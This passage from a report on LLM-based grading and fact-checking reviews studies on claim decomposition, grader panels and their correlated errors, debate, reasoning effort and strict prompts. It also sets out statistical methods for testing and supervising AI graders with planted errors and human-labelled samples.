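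Direct tests of splitting claims into smaller ones have mixed results. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but barely helped when the same evidence was repeated for every claim. On another dataset, splitting lowered balanced accuracy by about 5 points. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), breaking numerical claims into sub-questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model into side issues.

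Splitting a text into claims can go wrong, though usually not badly. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking veterinary advice, reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages inspected. Five of these involved a slight change of meaning, and none involved an invented or missing claim.

The score also depends on how finely the LLM splits the text. It could divide the student's Nobel claim into "Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics", which is true, and "He won it for relativity", which is false. The paragraph would then have five supported claims out of seven, and its score would rise from 67% to 71% although the student had written nothing new.

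### Adding facts to a list of accepted answers

A short answer may not need to be split into claims, but the grader can still look up facts. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) introduces FactForm, a grader for questions whose lists of accepted answers may be incomplete.

FactForm normally gives full credit to an answer that matches the list. For any other answer, the grader uses a short note of facts from Wikipedia. An LLM writes the note from the question alone, so a wrong answer can't influence the search. This is useful because a search for "Einstein failed mathematics" tends to bring up pages about the legend.

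The grader then fills in a fixed form, recording whether the student committed to one answer, how that answer compares with the list, and whether the note supports or contradicts it. If the answer differs from the list and the note doesn't show whether it is correct, the grader uses its own knowledge. The grader also records any false statement about the subject of the question. A program converts these entries into 90% of the score, and the other 10% is the grader's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

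Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 answers to general-knowledge questions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grader. People looked up the facts for 400 of the answers. The table compares FactForm with two graders that saw only the list. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the balanced error is the average of the other two columns.

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average loss on correct answers | Balanced error |
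|---|---|---|---|
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| List only, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| List only, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |

The gain comes from recognising correct answers that the list omits. FactForm is no better at rejecting wrong answers, and it gives them more credit than the right-or-wrong grader does. But it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the best of the study's eight other graders.

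The facts account for only part of this improvement. Without the note, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, still lower than that of the other graders. Giving the note to the graders that used only the list lowered their errors by just 0.017 to 0.019.

FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, roughly four times as much as an LLM grader that used only the list. The extra cost is worthwhile mainly when the list has gaps. On answers that the dataset's own labels counted as correct, the right-or-wrong grader did better. When GPT-6.1 Terra did the grading, FactForm's balanced error was no lower than that of the other graders. The test covered only short factual answers in English.

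### Missing, outdated and repeated sources

A claim's absence from a source is weak evidence that the claim is false. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that people had labelled unsupported in biographies written by Perplexity. In seven cases, the person's Wikipedia page as a whole seemed to rule the claim out, often only because it left out something it probably would have included if true. In another three, people had mislabelled the claim, typically because the information was somewhere other than the person's own page. In one case, Wikipedia was wrong.

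The sources a search finds may be unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) notes that fact-checking systems usually treat all their sources as equally reliable. A claim can then match an unreliable source perfectly and still be false. *MEDIAREF* (2026) suggests giving the checker background information on each source, such as who owns it and how it edits its work.

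In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims from different sources about invented people, places and products, so the models couldn't rely on memory. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse that preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

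Ten websites that copy one legend count as a single source, so a checker should trace each claim to its origin instead of counting pages. For the Nobel question, the prize committee's statement should outweigh any number of trivia sites.

### True claims in a bad argument

Suppose the student had written, "Einstein won the Nobel Prize, so he moved to the United States." Both facts are true, but the prize wasn't the reason for the move. A system that splits the sentence into two facts and drops the "so" will miss the error.

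*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this weakness with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. The researchers reordered events to change what seemed to cause what, but kept each event accurate. FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, scored the faithful summary above the misleading one 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When the same model judged the whole text at once, it favored the faithful summary 64.2% of the time. Zheng and colleagues improved on claim-by-claim methods by checking the order of events as well as the facts.

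Checking the order wouldn't catch every misleading text. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) points out that accurate statements can imply something false even when the logic is valid. An essay's argument therefore needs a separate reading, with all the connecting words intact.

Nonsense causes a different problem, because it may contain no claim to check. If the system drops every meaningless sentence, a page with one true fact and twenty lines of nonsense could score 100%. Rajendhran and colleagues' scoring method would give that page a lower score, because it also penalises texts with fewer checkable claims than usual, but it would also penalise a good philosophical essay. A safer approach is to report how much of the text the system left unchecked and to screen for nonsense separately.

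### Calculating instead of asking

For arithmetic, a calculation is better evidence than a model's opinion. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against companies' filed data. It passes each claim to a solver, a program that checks whether the claim is consistent with the figures. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. A user would also need to know how many correct claims it rejects.

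Calculation can also catch errors in algebra. In the trigonometry answer that Gemini 3 Pro marked too generously, the student had replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*. At *x* = 45°, the first expression equals 1 and the second equals 2, which is enough to prove the step wrong. A program should try several values, because expressions that aren't always equal can still match at some values, as these two do at *x* = 0.

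A grader should check code by running it in an isolated environment and comparing its output with known results. For a function that sorts a list, the tests should include an empty list and one with repeated values. A failed test shows a fault in the code, unless the test itself is wrong, and a pass shows only that the code worked on the inputs tested. An LLM can suggest more tests and comment on how clear the code is.

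**Proofs** need more preparation, because proof-checking software such as Lean can verify each step only after somebody has translated the proof into its formal language. If the translation changes the theorem, the software may approve a proof of the wrong statement, so a person should compare the formal statement with the original question. A failed translation doesn't show that the student's proof is wrong, since the translator may have been unable to fill in a step that a mathematician would accept.

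None of these tools can check whether the student chose the right calculation. A calculator could confirm the arithmetic in the swimming-pool answer that left out air pressure, but catching the omission requires understanding the question or having a correct solution.

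## Do more graders, longer reasoning or stricter instructions help?

All three can help, but none is dependable. Panels of graders add less than their size suggests, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Longer reasoning improves some graders and makes others worse. Strict instructions often just lower the marks, so graders catch more faulty work but also penalise more work that is sound. In one 2026 test, a strict prompt cut three open models' average marks to almost zero.

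### Why a panel needs different mistakes

A second grader helps only with the submissions that the first one gets wrong and the second gets right. Suppose two graders each miss a share *q* of the faulty submissions, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same submissions. The probability that both miss a faulty submission is

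P(both miss) = *q*² + *r* *q*(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.4, 16% of the faulty submissions get past both graders when *r* is 0. When *r* is 0.6, about 30% do, so the second grader catches only about a quarter of what the first one missed.

The result also depends on how the panel combines its verdicts. The table shows three independent graders, each with a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

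| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 40% | 5% |
| Flag if any of the three objects | 6% | 14% |
| Flag if at least two object | 35% | 0.7% |
| Flag only if all three object | 78% | 0.01% |

In a class with 20 faulty essays and 180 sound ones, one grader would catch 12 of the faulty essays and wrongly flag 9 sound ones. Flagging every essay that at least one of several graders marks as faulty would catch about 19 of the faulty essays but wrongly flag about 26 sound ones.

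A majority vote mainly reduces false alarms. It reduces misses only if each grader catches more than half of the faulty work, and otherwise it can increase them. If three independent graders each missed 70% of the faulty work, their majority vote would miss 78%.

### How independent the graders are

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often graders make the same mistakes. Their main panel had ten graders, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The graders chose between pairs of answers for which the better answer was already known. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

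*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation. The ten graders were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between three Gemini models (0.40).

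The equivalent number measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, but a panel with a higher number isn't always more accurate. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, which was still below the 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

Shared errors can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the graders significantly preferred one set of answers. In the category with the largest effect, 79% of samples gave a significant result when each of the 1,000 votes counted as separate evidence, but only 52% did when each pair counted once. In mathematics, the choice between these methods changed the conclusion in at most 2% of samples.

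A panel of graders may do worse than its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of short texts relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On three datasets, the nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent graders. The panel scored 0.2 percentage points higher than its best member on one dataset and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on the others. On the first dataset, the models were wrong in 9% of the cases where all nine agreed, whereas independent graders would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

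Some of those shared errors may be reasonable readings, since many items were ambiguous and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. Identifying the best member also requires items with known answers. But the Durham physics panel described earlier also made larger errors on average than its best member. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small open models that had the correct answers for reference. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

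Asking one model several times helps even less, because repetition removes only random errors. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had models mark 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematical reasoning to an AI assistant on Khan Academy, an online education service. Three people had also marked each conversation. The models nearly always repeated their first verdict, even when it was wrong, so taking the majority of seven runs instead of a single run raised agreement with the human marks by at most 0.02 on the kappa scale.

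### Debate

Graders in a panel normally vote separately. In a debate they read each other's verdicts and may change their own, which can correct a mistake or spread it.

Feng, Wang and colleagues concluded in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) that panels usually help and debates often hurt. They measured how often a grader changed its verdict on two answers when their order was reversed. A panel of three strong models did so on 6.7% of the easier pairs, compared with 7.2% for its best member. For a weaker panel, the figures were 11.6% and 13.3%.

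Debates between copies of Qwen3-4B, each given a different role, raised inconsistency from 13% to 33% on the easier pairs and from 39% to 65% on the harder ones. With Qwen3-30B, debate also raised inconsistency on the easier pairs, but lowered it from 65% to 52% on the harder ones. A grader can be consistently wrong, but across 13 models, the more consistent graders tended to be more accurate.

Debate reduced accuracy in every set-up that Laddha and colleagues tested. The most accurate debate, between copies of Qwen3-4B, was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the same model alone. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives graders little to discuss, so a grader that was right can switch to another grader's confident wrong verdict.

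An experiment on general questions, not grading, shows how this can happen. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small open model debate. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote for two of the three models tested, but unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 points more common than in the control condition. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer after reading the others' replies, the new answer was settled before the model wrote any reasoning of its own 65% of the time, compared with 22% in the control condition.

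Some evidence favours debate. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that a debate system called ChatEval improved correlation with human judgements by roughly 10–16% over a single grader. The tests covered open-ended questions and dialogue, where graders may have more to contribute than a verdict. But ChatEval usually made the Qwen models less consistent, so its benefits don't carry over to every model. An examiner who wants to try debate should record each grader's first verdict, because agreement reached after debate is weaker evidence.

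### Longer reasoning

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some let the user choose how much. This reasoning should help a grader follow an argument or redo a calculation, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The largest gains from reasoning come from small models. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three Qwen 3 models on choosing the better of two answers. Turning reasoning on raised the accuracy of the largest, Qwen 3 4B, from 77% to 96% on reasoning problems and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat questions. On ordinary chat, where it was already 95% accurate, it gained only one point. The smallest model gained about 2 points on the difficult chat questions and remained below the 50% expected from guessing.

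Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) found in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* that reasoning also helped Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap model, grade a computer-vision exam. Reasoning closed about three-quarters of the accuracy gap between Flash-Lite and the best grader in the study.

The results on the Khan Academy conversations are more mixed. The table shows each model's agreement with the human marks, measured by kappa, at different levels of reasoning.

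| Reasoning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | – | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Low | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| High | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash improved with more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, and the two smaller GPT models did worse at the low setting than with no reasoning. Frohn found a significant upward trend overall, but no single step between adjacent levels was significant. High reasoning nearly doubled the cost of GPT-5.4, from $3.22 to $6.12 per 1,000 marking decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro on its low setting was more accurate and cost $3.88, so changing the model was a better use of money than adding reasoning.

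Whether reasoning helps also depends on the task. Laddha and colleagues compared one-word verdicts with verdicts that included reasoning for 13 small models. On mathematics, one-word verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13, probably because the grader had the correct answer and often only needed to check that the submitted answer matched it. On general questions, reasoning was better for 8 of the 13. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on a set of questions about which person or thing a pronoun refers to.

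Reasoning can do harm in other ways. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step, the panel's accuracy on the first dataset fell from 72.0% to 69.2%, and the correlation between errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), GPT-5 rated ideas under lenient and strict prompts. Its ratings were most stable with minimal reasoning, with an agreement rate of 64%, compared with 32% at the highest reasoning setting. Longer reasoning also didn't reliably help models reject the nonsense questions in BullshitBench.

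So an examiner can't assume the highest setting is best. Reasoning seems most useful when a grader has to work something out and least useful when it only has to match an answer to a key, though the Khan Academy results don't fit any simple rule.

### Checking facts, writing criteria and solving the problem first

**Checking facts first** can help a grader notice errors it would otherwise miss. In the manuscript test described earlier, it nearly doubled the share of errors that two open models found, but they still missed most errors. An instruction to check facts also doesn't give the grader any new source to check them against.

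**Writing criteria first** makes verdicts more consistent. Feng and colleagues had graders write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers. The share of verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was reversed fell by 16%. They suggest that graders otherwise apply different standards to different pairs. They didn't test whether fixed criteria help a grader find false claims.

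Criteria written by researchers improved accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, adding criteria raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy on safety questions from 84% to 95%, a larger gain than reasoning gave. On reasoning problems, accuracy rose only from 77% to 79%. Criteria can describe a proper refusal, but the grader still has to find the wrong step in a calculation itself.

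**Solving the problem first** gives the grader an answer to compare with the submission, which helps only if that answer is right. As described earlier, GPT-4o graded worse when it used its own wrong answer as the key. Jayarao and colleagues raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy on reasoning problems from 77% to 86% by giving it an answer from a better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it reached 96% with its own reasoning and no reference answer. The smallest Qwen model did not improve with Claude's answer, so a weak grader may be unable to use even a good solution.

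### Strict prompts on two computer-science exams

One way to try to correct an overly generous grader is to tell it to be strict. Habibullah and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on two university exams. Two people had marked every script, and the researchers compared each model's total with the average of the two human totals.

The computer-vision exam had 570 students and was worth 35 marks. The two human markers differed by 2.61 marks on average. Several models did as well or better with a neutral prompt that described the grader as "strict but fair". The researchers then used a harsh prompt, under which the grader had to give flawed work the minimum defensible score and give no partial credit to code that didn't run.

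With the harsh prompt, 14 of 17 open models were off by more than 8 marks on average. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave an average mark of 0.00, and GLM-4-9B gave 0.56. The loss of accuracy didn't clearly depend on model size.

The leading closed models also became less accurate, but by a much smaller amount. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 marks, Claude Opus 5's from 3.5 to 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.9 to 2.8.

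The best version of GLM-4-32B had an average error of 2.68 marks with a neutral prompt, almost the same as the difference between the two human graders, but 9.66 marks with the harsh prompt. A university that tested only the neutral prompt could have approved the model, and an instructor could then have made its marks much less accurate by adding a few harsh sentences to the prompt.

The under-marking came from the rules about credit rather than the harsh tone. Replacing "harsh" with "rigorous" or "fair" while keeping those rules changed the error by only about 1 to 2 marks. The ban on partial credit was enough on its own to make two of three models stop grading. It also contradicted the rubric, which awarded marks for separate parts of the work. In two sets of results that the researchers read by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions marked zero had comments listing work that deserved partial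 credit. But conflict with the rubric can't be the whole explanation, because removing the rubric's breakdown of marks made the under-marking worse.

On the second exam, in machine learning, the same harsh prompt made 10 of the 17 open models less accurate and 7 more accurate. With the neutral prompt, most of the models had marked this exam too generously, and the harsh prompt offset some of that. A lenient prompt can likewise appear to improve grading when it offsets a model's harshness. It cut GPT-5.4's average error on the computer-vision exam from 4.7 marks to 2.7, because the model had been marking too low, but raised its error on the machine-learning exam from 4.3 to 8.3.

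Training on human marks worked better than rewording the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 marked answers from the two exams. On scripts not used in training, the models' average errors on the computer-vision exam were 1.8 to 2.0 marks. Harsh prompts changed their errors on either exam by at most about 0.3 marks. Both exams came from one university, so the trained models may not do as well elsewhere.

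Strictness also affects graders that only judge whether an answer is right. Laddha and colleagues found that a strict prompt lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 88% to 76% when it reasoned before giving a verdict, because it began to reject correct answers. A lenient prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 87% to 77%. Neither prompt had much effect on Qwen3-14B when it gave one-word verdicts.

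Some graders are already too strict. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that an LLM often found real mistakes in students' proofs but took off more marks than the teaching assistants did. The LLM also penalised students for skipping steps when the course allowed it. Asking such a grader to be stricter would make its marks worse without helping it find more mistakes.

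### Telling strictness from better judgement

A stricter grader nearly always catches more faulty work, so a lower miss rate doesn't show that it has become better at telling faulty work from sound work. Suppose a school flags every essay that scores below 6 out of 10, and tries two new grading prompts on 20 faulty essays and 180 sound ones. Prompt A takes one mark off every essay, while Prompt B lowers the marks of some faulty essays and leaves the sound ones unchanged.

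| Prompt and rule | Faulty essays flagged | Sound essays flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, flag below 6 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 60% | 5% |
| Prompt A, flag below 6 | 14 of 20 | 45 of 180 | 30% | 25% |
| Original, flag below 7 | 14 of 20 | 45 of 180 | 30% | 25% |
| Prompt B, flag below 6 | 14 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 30% | 5% |

Prompt A halves the miss rate, but the school could have achieved the same result by keeping the original prompt and flagging every essay below 7. Even Youden's *J* is misleading here, because it rises from 0.35 to 0.45 although Prompt A doesn't change the order of the essays. Prompt B is a real improvement because it catches more faulty essays at the same false-alarm rate.

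The school should therefore adjust the pass mark until both prompts wrongly flag the same share of sound essays, then compare their miss rates. It can also calculate how often a random sound essay gets a higher mark than a random faulty one, counting ties as half. Taking the same number of marks off every essay doesn't change this figure.

For marks out of 35 or 100, studies should report both the average error and the average signed error, which shows whether the grader marks too high or too low. On the computer-vision exam, Gemini Flash-Lite's average errors with lenient and strict prompts were similar in size, but the lenient prompt gave students 4.0 marks too many on average and the strict one 5.4 too few. If a grader is too harsh by about the same amount for everyone, a program can add the marks back. It can't correct a grader that gives everyone zero, because identical marks don't show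 which work was better.

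## How can a grader be tested and supervised?

The most direct way to test a grader is to plant known errors in real submissions and count how many it catches. Sixty planted errors can expose a poor grader but are too few to show that a grader is very good. Once a grader is in use, people should mark a random sample of all submissions, because checking only the flagged ones won't reveal errors in those the grader passed. In England, exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker for regulated qualifications. The EU classes automated marking as high-risk, but the main requirements don't apply until December 2027.

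### The planted-error test

A miss rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another, because it depends on the model, the prompt, the subject and the kind of error. Williamson cites advice to check an automated marker on every new exam, even if it did well on earlier ones. This is expensive because people first have to mark some answers to the new questions, and England's exam boards rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand.

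A teacher, an examiner or a benchmark builder could run the test as follows:

1. Collect about 60 real submissions, from weak to excellent. Include weak ones because errors may be harder to notice in work that has other faults.
2. Make a copy of each submission and plant one error in it. Choose errors that should cost marks under the mark scheme, such as a false central claim, a wrong detail, a missing condition or a broken step in the reasoning. Write down the deduction each one deserves, and have a second person confirm it.
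3. Make another copy of each submission that changes only the style. If an LLM does the rewording, a person should check that every claim has kept its meaning.
4. Add some nonsense, including off-topic answers, shuffled sentences and learned-sounding gibberish.
5. Grade everything in random order, with a separate request for each item so that the grader can't compare a copy with its original. Use the same model version, prompt and settings as in real use. Grade the originals twice to see how much the marks vary by chance.
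6. For each planted error, record whether the grader's comments name it and whether the mark is lower than the original's.

Suppose the 60 faulty copies give these results:

| | Mark fell | Mark didn't fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader named the error | 41 | 7 | 48 |
| Grader didn't name it | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The grader caught 48 errors and missed 12, a miss rate of 20%. An error counts as caught only if the grader's comment identifies it. "The treaty was signed in 1919, not 1918" would count, but "the second paragraph has some weaknesses" would not, because a grader could write that about almost any essay.

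The grader named 7 errors without lowering the mark, which suggests that the mark scheme needs a clearer deduction. It didn't name 12 other errors, but the mark still fell for 5 of them, possibly by chance. Chance would be enough to explain those 5 if about 25 of the 60 originals, the same proportion, also got a lower mark when graded again.

The reworded copies show how much style affects the marks and also help measure false alarms. If the grader objects to a claim in one of them, a person should check the objection before counting it as a false alarm, since real submissions contain errors that nobody planted.

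Anyone who rewrites the prompt after seeing which errors the grader missed needs new errors for the final test. Otherwise, the new prompt may only be good at finding the old errors.

### How many planted errors are enough

Another set of 60 errors would probably give a slightly different miss rate. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a miss rate *p* measured on *n* errors, the Wilson interval is

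(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With 12 misses in 60, it runs from about 12% to 32%.

A grader that catches all 60 errors could still have a true miss rate of up to about 5%. If its true miss rate is *q*, its chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *q*)⁶⁰, which is 5% when *q* is 4.9%. For a grader that misses none of *n* errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

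| Planted errors | 95% interval if the grader misses 20% | Upper limit if it misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% to 42% | 14% |
| 60 | 12% to 32% | 5% |
| 240 | 15% to 26% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 18% to 23% | 0.3% |

A school should choose an acceptable miss rate before it runs the test. The grader would have to catch at least 59 errors without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, and at least 299 to show that it is below 1%.

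These figures assume that the errors are independent. Six errors in each of ten essays give less information than one error in each of 60 essays, because the grader could miss all six if one essay confuses it. Results for any one kind of error are also much less certain. If the test includes 15 omissions and the grader misses 3 of them, the interval for its miss rate on omissions runs from 7% to 45%.

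The same caution applies when comparing graders. Suppose one grader misses 12 of the 60 errors and another misses only 6, with 4 errors missed by both. Then the first grader alone missed 8 errors, and the second alone missed 2. Two equally good graders would split 10 such errors at least that unevenly about 11% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

A large bias in the average mark takes fewer essays to find. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* calculated the smallest sample that would show a grader to be too harsh or too lenient. Harshness about grammar and similar traits often appeared in very small samples, but biases in scoring content and organisation usually took much larger ones. The number of essays needed is roughly

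*n* = (1.96 × *s*/*b*)²

where *b* is the average bias and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the grader's marks and the human ones. In that study, Llama 3.1 70B marked one set of essays 0.66 points too low on average and another 0.19 points too low. If *s* were 1 point, it would take about 9 essays to detect the larger bias and about 106 to detect the smaller one.

### Estimating the true share of faulty work

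A school or benchmark builder may want to know what share of all the submissions is faulty. The share that the grader flags is a biased estimate, but the test results can correct it:

true share = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is 1 minus the miss rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% flags 12% of 1,000 essays. The estimate is

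(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75 = 0.093

so about 93 essays are faulty. The grader catches 74 or 75 of these and wrongly flags about 45 of the sound ones, which together make up the 120 flags. The formula can't identify which flags are wrong.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that the correction is sensitive to noise in the estimated error rates when there are few human labels. For example, if the 95% specificity came from 3 false alarms in 60 sound copies, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 14%. The corrected share would be 13% if the rate were 2%, but negative if it were 14%, which is impossible. Sixty sound copies are therefore too few for the correction, although they may be enough to reject a bad grader.

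The correction also becomes unreliable when the grader is barely better than guessing. If the grader flags 30% of faulty essays and 25% of sound ones, the denominator is only 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

Error rates that were measured precisely can still be wrong for the work being graded. Planted errors, for example, may be easier to find than students' own. If the grader catches only 50% of real errors instead of 80%, a 12% flag rate means about 16% of the essays are faulty. The rates can also differ between classes or models, so using one pair of rates for every group can create false differences or hide real ones.

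### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

A random sample of the real submissions avoids the problem of unrealistic planted errors. Suppose a grader flags 12% of 5,000 essays, and people mark another 200 chosen at random. The people find that 9% of the 200 are faulty, while the grader flags 13% of them. The grader's flag rate was 4 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all the essays is 12% − 4% = 8%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, can be written as

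estimate = average grader verdict on the large set + average of (human − grader) on the small set

The grader's verdicts are cheap, so it is tempting to collect a huge number of them and very few human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that this can save only so much. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's right-or-wrong verdicts and the true ones. However many verdicts the grader supplies, an unbiased method still needs at least

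(1 − ρ²) × the number of human labels needed without the grader

The grader can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction ρ². Dorner and colleagues then considered a grader whose verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. For such a grader, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so a benchmark that would need 1,000 human labels without the grader would still need at least 500 with it.

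A high rate of agreement doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A grader that correctly judged 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones would save at most 39% of the labels. If it judged 99% of each correctly, it could save about 90%.

The essay grader described earlier missed 14 of 20 faulty essays and wrongly flagged 4 of 180 sound ones. It was right 91% of the time, but its ρ² is only 0.15, so even unlimited verdicts from it would reduce the human marking needed to estimate the share of faulty essays by at most 15%.

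In experiments on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A grader with a correct answer key may do better, because the limit of one half assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

Dorner and colleagues also show why the human labels have to cover every model in a comparison. A grader that marks yes-or-no questions from its own knowledge can exactly reverse a ranking. This happens when the models are all better than the grader and are right whenever it is right. They then disagree with it only on questions it gets wrong, so the best model disagrees most often and gets the lowest score. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading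 models from 2024.

These limits apply to methods that are right on average. Shen and colleagues instead accept a little bias in return for a steadier estimate. Their method estimates the true share of faulty work *x*, the sensitivity *S* and the false-alarm rate *F* at the same time. A submission that people have also marked falls into one of four groups:

| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it |
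|---|---|---|
| People find it faulty | *xS* | *x*(1 − *S*) |
| People find it sound | (1 − *x*)*F* | (1 − *x*)(1 − *F*) |

The table gives the probability of each group. If only the grader has judged a submission, the probability of a flag is *F* + (*S* − *F*)*x*. The method finds the values of *x*, *S* and *F* that make all the observed verdicts most probable, while keeping *S* and *F* within limits set by the human-marked sample. If people found 60 faulty submissions and the grader flagged 48 of them, *S* would have to lie between about 73% and 85%. Limits that are too narrow bias the estimate, and very wide limits do little to stabilize it.

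This approach reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that estimated separate rates for high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. The method still requires human labels, and because squared error is usually inversely proportional to their number, even the 30% reduction is equivalent to adding only about 40% more of them.

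### Supervising a grader in use

People can share the marking with an AI system in several ways. Williamson compares five, and each has a cost.

| Arrangement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| AI marks everything and people check a sample | If a wrong mark has no clear explanation, people may have to re-mark everything |
| AI marks everything and people review every mark | It saves no work, and the AI's mark may influence the reviewer |
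| AI and a person mark separately, and a reviewer looks at large differences | The reviewer has to understand the typical mistakes of both |
| AI marks most of the work and people mark what the system flags | Students' work gets different treatment, which may be unfair |
| AI marks some criteria and people mark the others | The same strength may earn marks twice |

Having a person and the AI mark each submission separately is the safest option for important exams, provided the person doesn't see the AI's mark first. It also produces the data needed to estimate the AI's error rates. But it saves little labour, since a person still marks every submission.

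A school that checks only flagged work will find the grader's false alarms but not its misses. To find those, it needs to read a random sample of the work that passed. In the example with 1,000 essays, the grader passes 880, of which about 19 are faulty. A teacher who reads 100 of the 880 at random will find about two faulty essays on average, and has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding none. Finding two would suggest that anywhere from about 5 to 62 faulty essays had passed. A small sample can therefore reveal a very high miss rate, but to estimate a low one well, the school has to combine results from several rounds of marking.

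Williamson warns that a model's confidence doesn't necessarily match its accuracy, so checking only low-confidence marks, as in the e-Assessment Association's example, isn't enough. The random sample should include work the system marked with high confidence.

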